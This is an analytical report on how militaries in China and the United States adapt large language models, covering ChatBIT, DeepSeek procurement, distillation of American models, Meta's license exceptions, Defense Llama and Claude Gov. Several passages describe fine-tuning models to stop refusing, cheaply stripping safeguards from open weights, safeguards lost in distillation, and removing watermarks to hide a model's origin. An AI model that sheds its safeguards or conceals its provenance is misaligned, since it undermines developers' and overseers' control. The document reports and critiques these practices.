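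Zhang and colleagues worked on open-source intelligence, which is gathered from public material. They thought general models invented too many facts to be used for it directly. They collected about 100,000 military dialogue records online and fine-tuned LLaMA-13B on them. The training was probably cheap. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) describes a university project that fine-tuned the same model on 70,000 shared ChatGPT conversations for about $300, a cost roughly consistent with the earlier estimate of 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP for ChatBIT.

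Reports differ on which version of Llama the team used. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), the Reuters story that made ChatBIT widely known, names Llama 2 but dates its release to February 2023, when Meta released the first Llama. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024), an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, also names Llama 2 but cites the paper that introduced the first Llama. Zhang and colleagues write "LLaMA-13B" in their abstract, using the first model's name and spelling.

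### Where "90 percent of GPT-4" came from

Zhang and colleagues compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, the model from the $300 project, on military questions. ChatBIT scored 2.4 points higher on a measure called BLEU and 1.6 to 3.2 points higher on three versions of another called ROUGE. Both measure how many words or phrases an answer shares with a reference answer, usually on a scale of 100. They are poor measures of truth, because an answer that gets a missile's range wrong but otherwise matches the reference loses very few points. ChatBIT may also have gained from familiarity with the style of the reference answers, as Salute-LLM and EdgeRunner 20B could have.

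Pomfret and Pang wrote that ChatBIT outperformed models "roughly 90% as capable" as GPT-4. Zhang and colleagues' abstract compares ChatBIT only with Vicuna. The 90 percent figure comes from an LMSYS test of Vicuna that used GPT-4 only as the judge, grading answers to 80 questions on a scale of 10. Vicuna scored 638 in total, 92 percent of ChatGPT's 693, and nearly tied with Google's Bard. The LMSYS team called the exercise "fun and non-scientific" and noted that GPT-4 was not good at judging code and mathematics. Cheung also reported Vicuna's result as 90 percent of GPT-4's performance.

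The weak test of ChatBIT is a better reason to doubt the model than the size of its training set. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, questioned how much 100,000 records could achieve when most models train on trillions of tokens. Models use those trillions of tokens for pretraining, however, which Meta had already done. Vicuna needed fewer records than ChatBIT to become a usable chatbot, and SALUTE improved on its base model after training on 255,000 military question-and-answer pairs.

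According to Pomfret and Pang, the researchers did not specify whether ChatBIT had been put into service. The researchers wrote that they would explore using it for strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions in the future. The Foundation for American Innovation's *China's Military Is Using Meta's AI. So What?* (2024) nevertheless describes the model as "deployed" by the PLA for at least five months, which the ChatBIT paper does not show.

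### Radar jamming and simulated forces

Other Chinese researchers used Llama as one component of a larger system. A team at AVIC, the state-owned aircraft maker, studied how a fighter could jam enemy radar to protect itself. Cheung explains that Llama 2 set the overall jamming parameters, while agents trained by reinforcement learning adjusted the tactics in real time. In simulation, this raised the agents' reward score by about 25 to 31 percent over their earlier results. The researchers defined the reward themselves, so it is hard to translate into a fighter's chance of survival, and a real radar operator may react in ways the simulation leaves out.

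Researchers at an institute of NORINCO, a state-owned arms maker, explored using the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 to control computer-generated forces, the simulated units that troops train against. Police researchers studied Llama for summarizing incidents and sorting reports, with a trial in the city of Yueqing.

The adaptation methods were the public ones described earlier, including LoRA and direct preference optimization. Cheung cites the ChatBIT paper in a passage on LoRA, which suggests that Zhang and colleagues used that method.

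Meta's license prohibited military use. Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use by the PLA was unauthorized. Beyond saying this, Meta could do little about weights that people had already downloaded. Within days, it exempted the US military from the ban.

The Foundation for American Innovation argued that the episode mattered less than it seemed because LLaMA-13B was not very powerful and China had better models of its own. It said DeepSeek-V2.5 already rivaled the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on most benchmarks. That weakens the case, at least as of late 2024, that Meta's early release gave the PLA something it could not have obtained from Chinese developers.

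### Patents and products for intelligence analysts

In June 2025 the threat intelligence company Recorded Future published the broadest survey of Chinese military intelligence tools based on generative AI. Haver found that the PLA and the defense industry had very likely used a mix of foreign and domestic models. She identified five patent applications from PLA institutes and lists the models named in four of them:

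| Filed | Institute | Purpose | Existing models named |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | AMS War Research Institute | Turn online reports into data on political and economic events | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| September 2024 | AMS Systems Engineering Institute | Summarize open-source intelligence | ChatGPT, GPT-4, Llama, Claude, ChatGLM and others |
| October 2024 | NUDT | Process satellite imagery | Llama 2 7B, Code Llama 7B |
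| December 2024 | AMS Military Science Information Research Center | Write Chinese news briefs from English websites | Llama, BLOOM, ChatGLM, Qwen, Baichuan |

ChatGLM comes from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and BLOOM from BigScience, an international research project. Geng Guotong, one of ChatBIT's two military authors, is the first inventor on the December application, so his group was considering Chinese base models alongside Llama within months of publishing ChatBIT.

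A patent that names a model is weak evidence that the model was used. Applicants often list every model that could fill a role so that a competitor cannot avoid the patent by swapping one for another. The June application is more specific because it describes using OpenAI's programming interface to fine-tune a model.

A NORINCO institute made the most ambitious proposal, the plan to train a model on five kinds of intelligence. Haver dates the patent application to December 2024, but the date in the patent record she cites is October. The institute planned to start from a military model based on ChatGLM and adapt it with parameter-efficient fine-tuning, a family of methods that includes LoRA. Military specialists would check the training examples, and the model would get the latest intelligence from a separate data store.

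Two companies come closer to showing actual use. DataExa advertises a military model called Tianji for more than 70 applications, and a 2023 video of Tianji's interface indicates that its intelligence chatbot runs on ChatGLM. TRS, which sells software for open-source intelligence, says in its 2024 annual report that it adopted a DeepSeek model as the base of its own model in April 2024. TRS lists NUDT and the PLA's National Defense University among the customers for the intelligence version.

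Both companies have an interest in exaggerating, as Haver warns. TRS's account is still better evidence of adoption than a patent, because the company names two customers. But both are universities, and TRS's entire open-source intelligence business earned only 25 million renminbi, about $3.4 million, in 2024.

Haver also found hundreds of likely references to generative AI in procurement records, but only three likely purchases or attempted purchases for intelligence work. One was a shipbuilding research institute's request for a text-processing tool with an "OpenAI interface". She infers that the institute probably wanted OpenAI's technology, but it may only have wanted software that followed OpenAI's interface format, which many other developers, including DeepSeek, have copied.

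### The shift to DeepSeek and Qwen

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. By late May, Haver had counted more than 150 references to DeepSeek in PLA and defense-industry procurement records, including some repeated mentions in the same document. ChatGLM and Qwen appeared far less often. Pentagon officials wrote in their 2025 report to Congress, quoted by DefenseScoop (2025), that Chinese progress during 2024 had narrowed the gap with leading American models.

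Later counts show the same preference. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of PLA procurement documents over six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek. In *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*, Reuters reports a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek models and one that mentioned Qwen. Reuters could not verify all the tenders Jamestown had seen.

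These counts are weak evidence of the scale of use. A tender shows that a unit wanted a system, but the supplier may have delivered it late, badly or not at all. A unit that downloads a free model and runs it on computers it already owns has no reason to publish a tender.

McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describe an August 2025 request for a DeepSeek system to translate documents, extract key information and analyze flight paths. Another request was for using DeepSeek to control groups of unmanned vehicles. A unit in Anhui requested a cyber training range that worked with DeepSeek and offered "intelligent attack" functions, and a further request concerned propaganda and "psychological attack". CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, reports that Unit 61716, which conducts psychological warfare against Taiwan, has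 worked with a Chinese company on a system powered by DeepSeek.

Evidence of the hardware involved is rare, but in May 2025 a PLA laboratory requested 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which are under US export controls, for research on electromagnetic and infrared modeling with "DeepSeek-70B" and Alibaba's Qwen-32B. Together, the chips have about 1.28 terabytes of memory. Fully fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 1.12 terabytes at 16 bytes per parameter, whereas two chips are enough to run one. The laboratory may have intended to retrain the model, but it could also have wanted to serve many users or run other software. At 40 percent of peak speed, the 16 chips could repeat all of SALUTE's training in about a day.

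The name "DeepSeek-70B" also makes it less clear that the laboratory was switching to Chinese technology. The only model of that size that DeepSeek had released by then was a version of Meta's Llama, fine-tuned on outputs from R1. If the laboratory meant that model, it was asking for one built on an American base model.

Private companies won most of the contracts that Cheung and Lau examined. One of the largest winners, 100 Trust, builds its computing systems mainly on Huawei processors and AI chips. Many of the procurement documents that McFaul and Bresnick reviewed require domestic technology. Running a Chinese model on Chinese chips reduces the PLA's dependence on foreign suppliers, though the laboratory that asked for H100s evidently preferred American hardware.

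PLA experts disagree about how useful DeepSeek is. The head of a technical committee at one of AVIC's aircraft design institutes said his team already used it. Researchers at NUDT wrote that DeepSeek's design cuts the energy used in training by about 40 percent compared with "GPT-4-class" systems, but OpenAI has never published GPT-4's energy use, so the comparison can only be a guess.

Critics at the PLA's artillery and air defense academy consider R1 too large for small unmanned vehicles. They prefer V3, which Cheung and Lau describe as more compact, but warn that V3 sometimes assigns targets too aggressively. R1 and V3 are the same size, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3's base model further, so either the critics or the summary of their work is wrong. Other evaluators complain of small test samples and of results they could not reproduce when the network was under stress. Cheung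 and Lau conclude that adoption is still "nascent".

### Distillation by military institutions

In July 2026 Reuters published a review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation had analyzed over 60 of the papers. Reuters verified them and found about two dozen more cases with military links. In *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, Baptista (2026) reported that researchers had trained domestic systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and that distillation was widespread in military institutions.

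Much of this distillation is meant to shrink models to fit on small devices. NUDT researchers compressed an image-processing model so that drones could analyze live video and support navigation and targeting even when communications were cut. AMS researchers ran a distilled target-recognition model on tactical hardware during a simulated operation with drones, ships and unmanned submarines. Reuters does not report that either group used an American teacher model.

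The total of 80 is therefore not a count of military systems trained on ChatGPT or Claude. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) names four studies in which researchers trained a model on the outputs of American models. One of these, from Guizhou Minzu University, has no stated military link.

The clearest military case comes from PLA Unit 96941 in Beijing. *Code summarization based on large model knowledge distillation* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model built to explain in a sentence what a piece of code does. ChatGPT was good at this, but using it meant sending the code to an outside company, which many organizations cannot accept. The team instead trained an open-source model on GPT-3.5's summaries. The resulting model has only 350 million parameters, small enough for an ordinary laptop, and the team describes it as comparable to GPT-3.5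 at this task.

According to Reuters, the unit used GPT-3.5 to process sensitive military source code, and its new model was to run entirely within Chinese military networks. The paper's abstract doesn't mention military code. Sending secret code to OpenAI would also have defeated the purpose of the method, which is to use GPT-3.5 to train a new model on code that can be shared, then use that model on code that can't.

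The unit's work may also largely repeat American research. The abstract opens almost sentence for sentence like that of *Distilled GPT for Source Code Summarization* (Su and McMillan, 2023), from the University of Notre Dame. The Chinese paper is therefore weak evidence of original research, but it does show that a PLA unit could apply a published method, which is most of what adaptation requires.

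Reuters and Jamestown disagree about the unit. Reuters calls it a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit. Cheung thinks it may belong to the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, because the PLA gives Rocket Force units numbers beginning with 96.

Researchers at North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate synthetic training data for a text classifier. They proposed using the classifier to monitor social media and moderate content, which is closer to censorship than to warfare. For this study, Cheung's report cites a paper on attacks against military command systems, apparently because three of the report's notes are mixed up. A paper on classifying text with limited hardware, listed under another note, fits the description much better. Reuters gives the same account of the study.

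Anthropic told Reuters that it does not offer Claude commercially in China or to firms controlled by Beijing, and that it monitors for violations. It also warned that a distilled model may lose the original's safeguards. Losing them hardly matters for a small classifier that learns only to sort text, but it matters more for a model that learns to plan or write code.

A third study, *基于思维链的大语言模型知识蒸馏* by Li, Pu and colleagues, aimed at general reasoning. The team, from Xidian University and a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police, had a large model write out its reasoning and fine-tuned a smaller model on the results. Cheung identifies the large model as OpenAI's InstructGPT and reports that it produced eight responses to each question and that the team corrected the weaker ones by hand.

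Cheung argues that these projects are a deliberate effort to capture frontier reasoning, the most expensive ability to develop. The Xidian paper fits that description, but the code summarizer and the text classifier were trained for much narrower tasks. None of the named teacher models was a frontier model by 2026. OpenAI introduced InstructGPT in January 2022, and Haiku was the smallest Claude 3 model.

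Some of the other evidence for concealment is weaker. Cheung cites a University of Science and Technology of China paper as a case of researchers trying to hide a model's origins. Judging by its title and Cheung's own note, the paper is about an attack on federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model without pooling their data. The attacker uses distillation to make a tampered contribution look normal, not to hide that someone copied ChatGPT. A separate study by PLA-affiliated researchers, on removing the watermarks that can reveal a model's source, is closer to Cheung's point.

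Cheung also cites a test in which researchers got Chinese models to misstate their identity. Qwen-Max identified itself as Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its creator. Such answers suggest that the training data contained text from Claude and OpenAI's models, but they don't show who collected it or whether they meant to copy anything. The US Army's TRACLM made the same kind of mistake after training on public examples.

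### How representative are the published papers?

Chinese journals typically take one to two years to publish, so the papers describe experiments on models from 2023 and 2024. Cheung concludes that they show the minimum of what Chinese institutions can do today. That conclusion is reasonable for technical skill, because researchers who could distill GPT-3.5 can probably distill a newer model. It is less certain for military use, because systems that had only been tested in a laboratory may still not be in use.

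A team with a valuable operational system has good reason to keep it secret, while a university group may publish a small experiment because it was easy to finish. The public record could therefore omit the PLA's best work and also overstate how often its units use such models.

### China's response and the dispute over distillation

China has rejected the American accusations about distillation, accusing Washington of AI "hegemonism" and arguing that American companies have done similar things. Moonshot has denied the Trump administration's claim that it built Kimi K3 through distillation and attributes the model to its own innovations. A commentary from Fudan University interprets the American campaign as a sign of unease about Chinese progress, especially in open-source models.

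Distillation is ordinary practice in the industry, and SALUTE, TRACLM and EdgeRunner 20B all used it in some form. Baptista notes that the dispute is over unauthorized extraction. OpenAI's current policies prohibit using its models' outputs to develop competing models and require its approval for national security uses. A PLA unit would break the approval requirement even if its small code summarizer did not compete with any OpenAI product.

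Such rules would be hard to enforce in China. Cheung quotes a legal scholar at Xiangtan University who considers it practically impossible to enforce the bans on distillation in the terms for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The scholar argues that copyright protects how something is expressed, while distillation copies what a model does. The scholar also proposes a law that would let Chinese developers distill foreign models for a set fee, even if the owners object.

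Trevor Koverko, who co-founded the AI data company Sapien, told Reuters that distilled models remain less capable than their teacher models. That is usually true of general ability, but Salute-LLM beat its teacher on a narrow military test. A military that needs a model for one task on a closed network may benefit greatly from a distilled model, even if it is worse at everything else.

Chinese military researchers have begun to treat distillation as a threat to their own models too. In January 2026, a team at the PLA's Army Engineering University published a paper on data-free distillation, which copies a model's abilities without access to its weights. The team proposed masking the information that a model's public outputs reveal about its internal logic.

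## What changed when Meta opened Llama to US defense?

Meta's ban on military use, which ChatBIT's developers ignored, also covered the Pentagon, at least on paper. In its acceptable use policy for Llama 3, Meta prohibited using the model for activities that risk death or injury, listing "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" as the first examples. It also prohibited work on anything subject to ITAR, the US export rules for weapons and military technology.

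Parts of the US government were using Llama anyway. Meta (2024) told a federal consultation that departments and agencies were building tools on Llama 2, and the Army had built its second TRACLM on it. Meta may have approved some of this work privately. In its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, it invites government agencies to request permission for prohibited uses and says it considers these requests case by case.

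### The announcement of November 4, 2024

In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Clegg (2024) announced that Meta was making Llama available to US defense and national security agencies and the companies supporting them. Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, named 14 companies, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir, Anduril and Scale AI. According to Deccan Herald, a spokesperson said Meta would also share the models with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The newspaper described the move as an exception to the policy.

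Clegg wrote that language models could help with logistics, tracking terrorist financing and cyber defense, but his larger argument was about competition with China. He expected the world to settle on one open standard for AI, as it had with Linux and Android, and wanted that standard to be American. Meta also had a commercial interest in this argument. Fortune (2024) interpreted Clegg's post as an attempt to present Meta's version of open-source AI as the correct one, and noted that Meta was an investor in Scale AI.

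The announcement came three days after Reuters published its story about ChatBIT, but Meta's plans predated it. On an October 30 earnings call, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta was "working with the public sector to adopt Llama across the US government", as quoted in Engadget's *Meta opens its Llama AI models to government agencies for national security*. Scale AI also had a military version of Llama ready to demonstrate on the day of the announcement.

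The Reuters story may still have affected the timing or the tone. In the Deccan Herald story, two people with knowledge of Meta said that executives feared harsh regulation of open-source AI and that the ChatBIT report had heightened those fears. The executives had some reason to worry. According to CNAS's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* (2024), Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, responded to the Reuters story by calling for a bill that could have stopped American developers from releasing weights.

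### Defense Llama

The model Scale AI demonstrated was Defense Llama, a fine-tuned Llama 3. Scale AI's *Defense Llama* (2024) says the model is intended for planning military or intelligence operations and understanding an adversary's vulnerabilities. A planner might ask how an enemy would attack a US base, then prepare for such an attack. The model is available only through Scale AI's Donovan platform, in controlled government environments.

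In DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024), Dan Tadross, who ran Scale AI's federal delivery, explained how the company trained Defense Llama. The team fine-tuned the model on military doctrine, the law of war and Pentagon policy. It then used reinforcement learning from human feedback to adjust the tone, with examples based on the intelligence agencies' style guides.

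The team mainly wanted to stop the model from refusing military questions. Tadross said an officer who gets the answer "seek a diplomatic solution" during an exercise will slam the laptop closed. At the demonstration, he asked what tactics Iran had used against coalition forces. A commercial model refused to answer, while Defense Llama wrote several paragraphs.

DefenseScoop reports that Scale AI developed the model "over the last year", but Llama 3 had been out for less than seven months. The project either began with another model or took less than a year. Either way, much of the work happened while Meta's public policy still banned military use. Scale AI describes the model as a collaboration with Meta, so the company presumably had permission.

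Scale AI's announcement gives no test scores, model size or amount of training data. The best-known public criticism concerns an advertisement on Scale AI's website, in which Defense Llama recommended guided bombs for destroying a concrete building with little collateral damage. The Intercept (2024) asked munitions experts about the example. Trevor Ball, a former Army bomb disposal technician, pointed out that the answer described a 500-pound penetrating bomb, which the US arsenal does not contain. He also said nobody could give useful advice without knowing more about the building. Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force targeting officer, said no American targeting unit would choose weapons this way.

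Scale AI replied that the example did not represent what the deployed model produces, and added a caption saying it was for demonstration only. If so, the errors reveal little about the model's accuracy, but the public has almost nothing else to judge it by. At the DefenseScoop demonstration, the model answered a similar question by listing factors such as the hardness of the target and its distance from civilian buildings, which is some of the context the experts found missing from the advertisement. But the demonstration mostly showed that Defense Llama would answer such questions, and it provided little evidence that the answers were correct.

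Removing refusals also makes accuracy more important, because an officer who gets a refusal will look elsewhere, but one who gets a confident wrong answer may not. N.R. Jenzen-Jones, who directs the consultancy Armament Research Services, told The Intercept that a nonspecialist is less likely to question incorrect technical data.

Tadross said some users in combatant commands and other military groups already had access to the model on certain networks, but would not name the networks or the units. This is evidence of experimentation, but it doesn't show that anyone had used the model to plan an operation.

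### Lockheed Martin and the quieter uses

Lockheed Martin added Llama to its AI Factory, the company's system for developing AI tools. Clegg lists the uses as generating code, analyzing data and improving business processes, tasks for which any large engineering company might use a language model. Oracle was using Llama to combine aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could diagnose faults faster. A later Army pilot project paired AI with augmented and virtual reality to speed up routine repairs.

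For a contractor, though, even ordinary office work could violate the old policy. A programmer writing missile software might be working on ITAR-controlled material, which the policy prohibited whatever the task. The exception probably mattered more for this kind of work than for planning airstrikes.

None of these announcements includes a measured result, such as hours saved or faults found.

### More allies, then new licenses

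In September 2025, Meta extended access to Llama to France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and European Union institutions (Kaplan, 2025, *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*). Kaplan gave a more practical reason for using Llama than Clegg had. A government can download the model, fine-tune it on its own secret data and run it in the field without sending anything to an outside provider.

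Meta announced these exceptions but left the ban in its public terms. The Llama 4 policy, reproduced by ScanCode LicenseDB, still forbids military use in the same words. It also forbids removing safety measures, which could include training a model not to refuse requests, as Scale AI had done with Llama 3. A contractor doing the same with Llama 4 would want Meta's permission to cover both the military use and the removal of safety measures.

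European contractors also faced a restriction that Kaplan's announcement does not mention. According to Meta's FAQ, the terms for Llama 4 and some earlier models do not give companies based in the EU the right to develop with multimodal versions, which process images as well as text. A French arms maker could still buy a product that an American company had built on those versions.

Some allies and partners with permission to use Llama chose other models. The SALUTE team in South Korea chose Qwen3, and EdgeRunner AI, which Kaplan lists as a Meta partner, chose gpt-oss-20b.

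Meta's license terms changed in 2026, when it released open weights from its newer Muse family. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) announced a 30-billion-parameter model under Apache 2.0, a standard software license. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, Willison (2026) called this a step up from the "janky" Llama licenses. Meta wrote a new license for Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters.

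| Model | Released | License | Military use under the public terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | Meta's own | Banned |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Meta's own | Banned, with exceptions announced separately |
| gpt-oss | August 2025 | Apache 2.0 | No specific ban |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Apache 2.0 | No specific ban in the license |
| Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | Muse Model License | Not mentioned in Meta's announcement |

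Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes the new license only as having "limited commercial terms". Muse Glimmer's terms are also somewhat unclear, because *Meta AI*, a page by the hosting company Baseten, mentions a usage policy alongside the Apache license.

Adapting Muse Glimmer takes little computing power. Hugging Face estimates that one H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory is enough for LoRA and eight are enough for full fine-tuning. One H100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed would take about half a day to train the model on one pass through SALUTE's 107 million tokens of doctrine.

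### What can a license do once the weights are public?

Meta can't see what people do with weights they have downloaded. According to its FAQ, it has no access to inputs or outputs unless users share them. ChatBIT came to light because its developers published a paper. GZERO Media writes that Meta took unspecified action against the developers, but Pomfret and Pang report only that the company said it took measures to prevent misuse.

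When Meta learns of a violation, it can sue or refuse permission to use later models. These threats work on Lockheed Martin, which has assets that American courts can reach and government contracts to protect. They might also deter a Chinese company with customers abroad. They have almost no effect on a PLA institute, which can keep its copy and download the next release through someone else.

The original ban therefore probably held back American contractors more than the Chinese military, which is a strong argument for Meta's exception. It is unclear how much the ban held contractors back, since Scale AI was able to work with Meta before the policy changed.

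Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies.

OpenAI avoided most of these questions by releasing gpt-oss under Apache 2.0. Anyone may use, change and redistribute the models, provided they keep the legal notices. In the accompanying usage policy, OpenAI asks users to obey the law and does not single out military work. A defense company needs no exception to use them and can name its product as it likes.

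The Llama licenses restrict adaptation more. For Llama 2 and Llama 3, Meta prohibited using their outputs to train other models, which ruled out distillation. Meta has allowed this since Llama 3.1, but anyone who distributes the resulting model must start its name with "Llama".

The Apache 2.0 license gives the PLA the same permission as it gives the US Army. A developer that chooses this license cannot object on contractual grounds to a Chinese military derivative, though having such grounds helped Meta little in the case of ChatBIT.

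### Open weights and national security

Supporters of restricting open weights argue that publishing them gives an adversary an expensive model for free. A ban on publishing could keep the newest American models from the PLA for a while, but it would also take them away from American contractors and allies. One objection, made in a Just Security article, is that Chinese developers also learn from closed models, so blocking every route would mean keeping American AI from the rest of the world. William Hannas of Georgetown's CSET told Pomfret and Pang that he saw no way to keep China out.

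Supporters of openness also argue that public scrutiny makes software safer and that a country grows stronger when others widely use and build on its models. For a military, the most concrete benefit is control over its own copy of a model. Closed models supplied under contract can provide some of the same benefits. Fortune (2026) reports that the Pentagon's GenAI.mil offers versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok.

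By 2026, US lawmakers were also worried about Chinese open-weight models entering American systems. On November 20, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two House committees, published a joint report on American companies' use of these models. Their investigation focused on Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The report's 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

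In the foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the chairs compare the models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress created a $5 billion program to remove. They argue that models are harder to trace because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. They also warn that the models' behavior can differ in ways that ordinary tests may miss. That concern would apply to a military derivative even on a network with no connection to China.

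The comparison with Huawei is weaker when it comes to how hard the technology is to remove. Replacing a model takes months, according to the foreword, and the TRACLM team changed base models twice.

The chairs also point out that users can strip the safeguards from a powerful Chinese model for a few thousand dollars in computing. That argument applies to open weights from any country, yet the chairs want more American ones. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, they asked the administration to give American open-weight developers access to federal computing and to direct agencies to use their products. The report itself found that the United States lacks an open-weight alternative at the price and performance buyers want, so a ban could leave contractors with worse or more expensive models until American developers catch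 up.

A ban in federal contracts would be easier to enforce than Meta's license, because the government can withhold payment from a company that breaks it or stop hiring that company. The ban would still have to define what counts as a Chinese model. A derivative like Salute-LLM clearly has a Chinese base, but an American model trained partly on Qwen's outputs is harder to classify. The chairs propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of a product's AI components, which could help trace a model's origins.

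The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, dropped a flat ban on foreign AI from a draft contract clause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*. The revised draft would require contractors to maximize their use of American language models but would let them keep incidental foreign open-source components that pose no security or foreign-control risk.

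## How do government editions of commercial models work on classified networks?

A military can download Llama but not the best models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, so it needs a government edition to use those. For secret work, that edition has to run inside a classified enclave, a computing environment cut off from public networks and approved for secret data.

### Getting a model into an enclave

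Usually, a cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google runs data centers that the government has cleared for classified work, and the AI developer supplies a copy of the model's weights. Cleared staff bring the copy onto the classified network on physical media or through equipment that lets data flow in only one direction. Software on the network loads the weights onto chips in the data center and gives users a chat window or an API. An analyst's questions about a secret document and the model's answers stay on the classified network.

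The Pentagon's May 2026 agreements include both model developers and cloud providers. DW listed seven companies, and The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* adds Oracle. OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which now owns Grok's developer, xAI) and the startup Reflection make models. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle probably matter more for their cloud services.

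The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the most detailed public account of how these models are deployed and updated. According to the order, Anthropic supplies its model to the Pentagon or to a main contractor and then has no part in running it. The model does not change with use. Anthropic can't patch it like ordinary software, so an update means training a new model and replacing the old one. The cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new model before approving it for use. Much of this account comes from a sworn statement by Anthropic's head of public sector, who has an interest in the outcome, but the government did not rebut the statement and relied on its description of the testing.

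An official must review and release any data that leaves an enclave, so by default the developer receives no prompts, answers or error reports. This protects secrets, but it also denies developers the information they use to find faults in their public products.

The government can choose to share some of what it learns with developers. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), based on more than 400 pages of contract documents, reports that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI can receive test questions for military tasks and briefings on missions and threats. The contracts were signed in July 2025 and are worth up to $200 million each. A developer could use this material to improve its next model without seeing any real conversations. The Pentagon's plans to let companies train on classified data would go much further.

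### What the security levels certify

The Pentagon assigns each cloud environment an Impact Level based on the most sensitive data it may hold. Levels 1 and 3 no longer exist, and top secret systems need a separate approval.

| Level | Data the environment may hold |
|---|---|
| Impact Level 2 | Public and other low-sensitivity information |
| Impact Level 4 | Controlled unclassified information, such as personnel records |
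| Impact Level 5 | More sensitive unclassified information, including data in some national security systems |
| Impact Level 6 | Classified information up to secret |
| Top secret | Information whose release could do exceptionally grave damage |

Claude received approval for Levels 4 and 5 in June 2025. Anthropic also needed approval, and the Pentagon's security agency vetted the company for 18 months before giving it a top secret facility clearance.

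These approvals concern data security, so assessors check matters such as encryption, access and separation from other networks. An inaccurate model, such as one that makes up a missile's range, can still run at Level 6 if only people with clearance can see its answers.

### Claude Gov

Defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, since March 2025. When Anthropic announced these models in June 2025, it said they refused less often when working with classified material and were better at languages important to intelligence work, but it published no scores to support this.

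In 2025, the ordinary commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which shows why refusals matter to government customers. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem.

The California order describes the safeguards on both versions:

| Safeguard | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training to follow human values and intentions | Yes | Yes, though with fewer refusals by Anthropic's account |
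| Monitoring during use | Detects activity Anthropic considers harmful and can sometimes intervene | Records risk scores that Anthropic cannot read, and cannot intervene |
| Usage policy | Standard restrictions | Fewer restrictions, which Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing |

By January 2026, the policy for the Pentagon's suppliers allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

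Of these safeguards, only the training can make Claude Gov decline a request. The risk scores might help a government auditor, but only if the government looks at them.

### ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Gov in January 2025 for agencies that wanted to run ChatGPT in their own Microsoft cloud. The company now has a military edition, ChatGPT Mil, for unclassified work, and a separate agreement covers its models on classified networks. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that ChatGPT Mil offers chat, file uploads, projects and custom GPTs, which are reusable versions of the chatbot set up for one task, such as filling out travel forms. The Pentagon plans to add other features.

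Google's edition, Gemini for Government, was the first on the Pentagon's unclassified chatbot platform. Google can also supply Gemini on disconnected hardware for classified work, so one company can provide both the model and the enclave.

Even less is public about Grok for Government. TechRadar's *Pentagon rolls out ChatGPT and Grok built for 'warfighter needs'* contrasts ChatGPT Mil, an everyday assistant, with Grok, which is supposed to bring "immediate productivity gains", a description that doesn't distinguish it much from other chatbots.

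DefenseScoop calls these models "military-tuned", but the public descriptions mostly cover features and security. They do not establish whether OpenAI, Google or xAI retrained the weights or only changed the instructions and software around the model. ChatGPT Mil could therefore be a full military derivative or nearly the same model as the public ChatGPT.

The terms of use have changed more clearly. OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses until 2024, and Google dropped a similar ban in 2025. The May 2026 agreements allow "lawful operational use". Altoona Mirror's *Pentagon to use AI on classified systems after tech deals* (2026) reports that one company said its agreement requires human oversight in certain situations.

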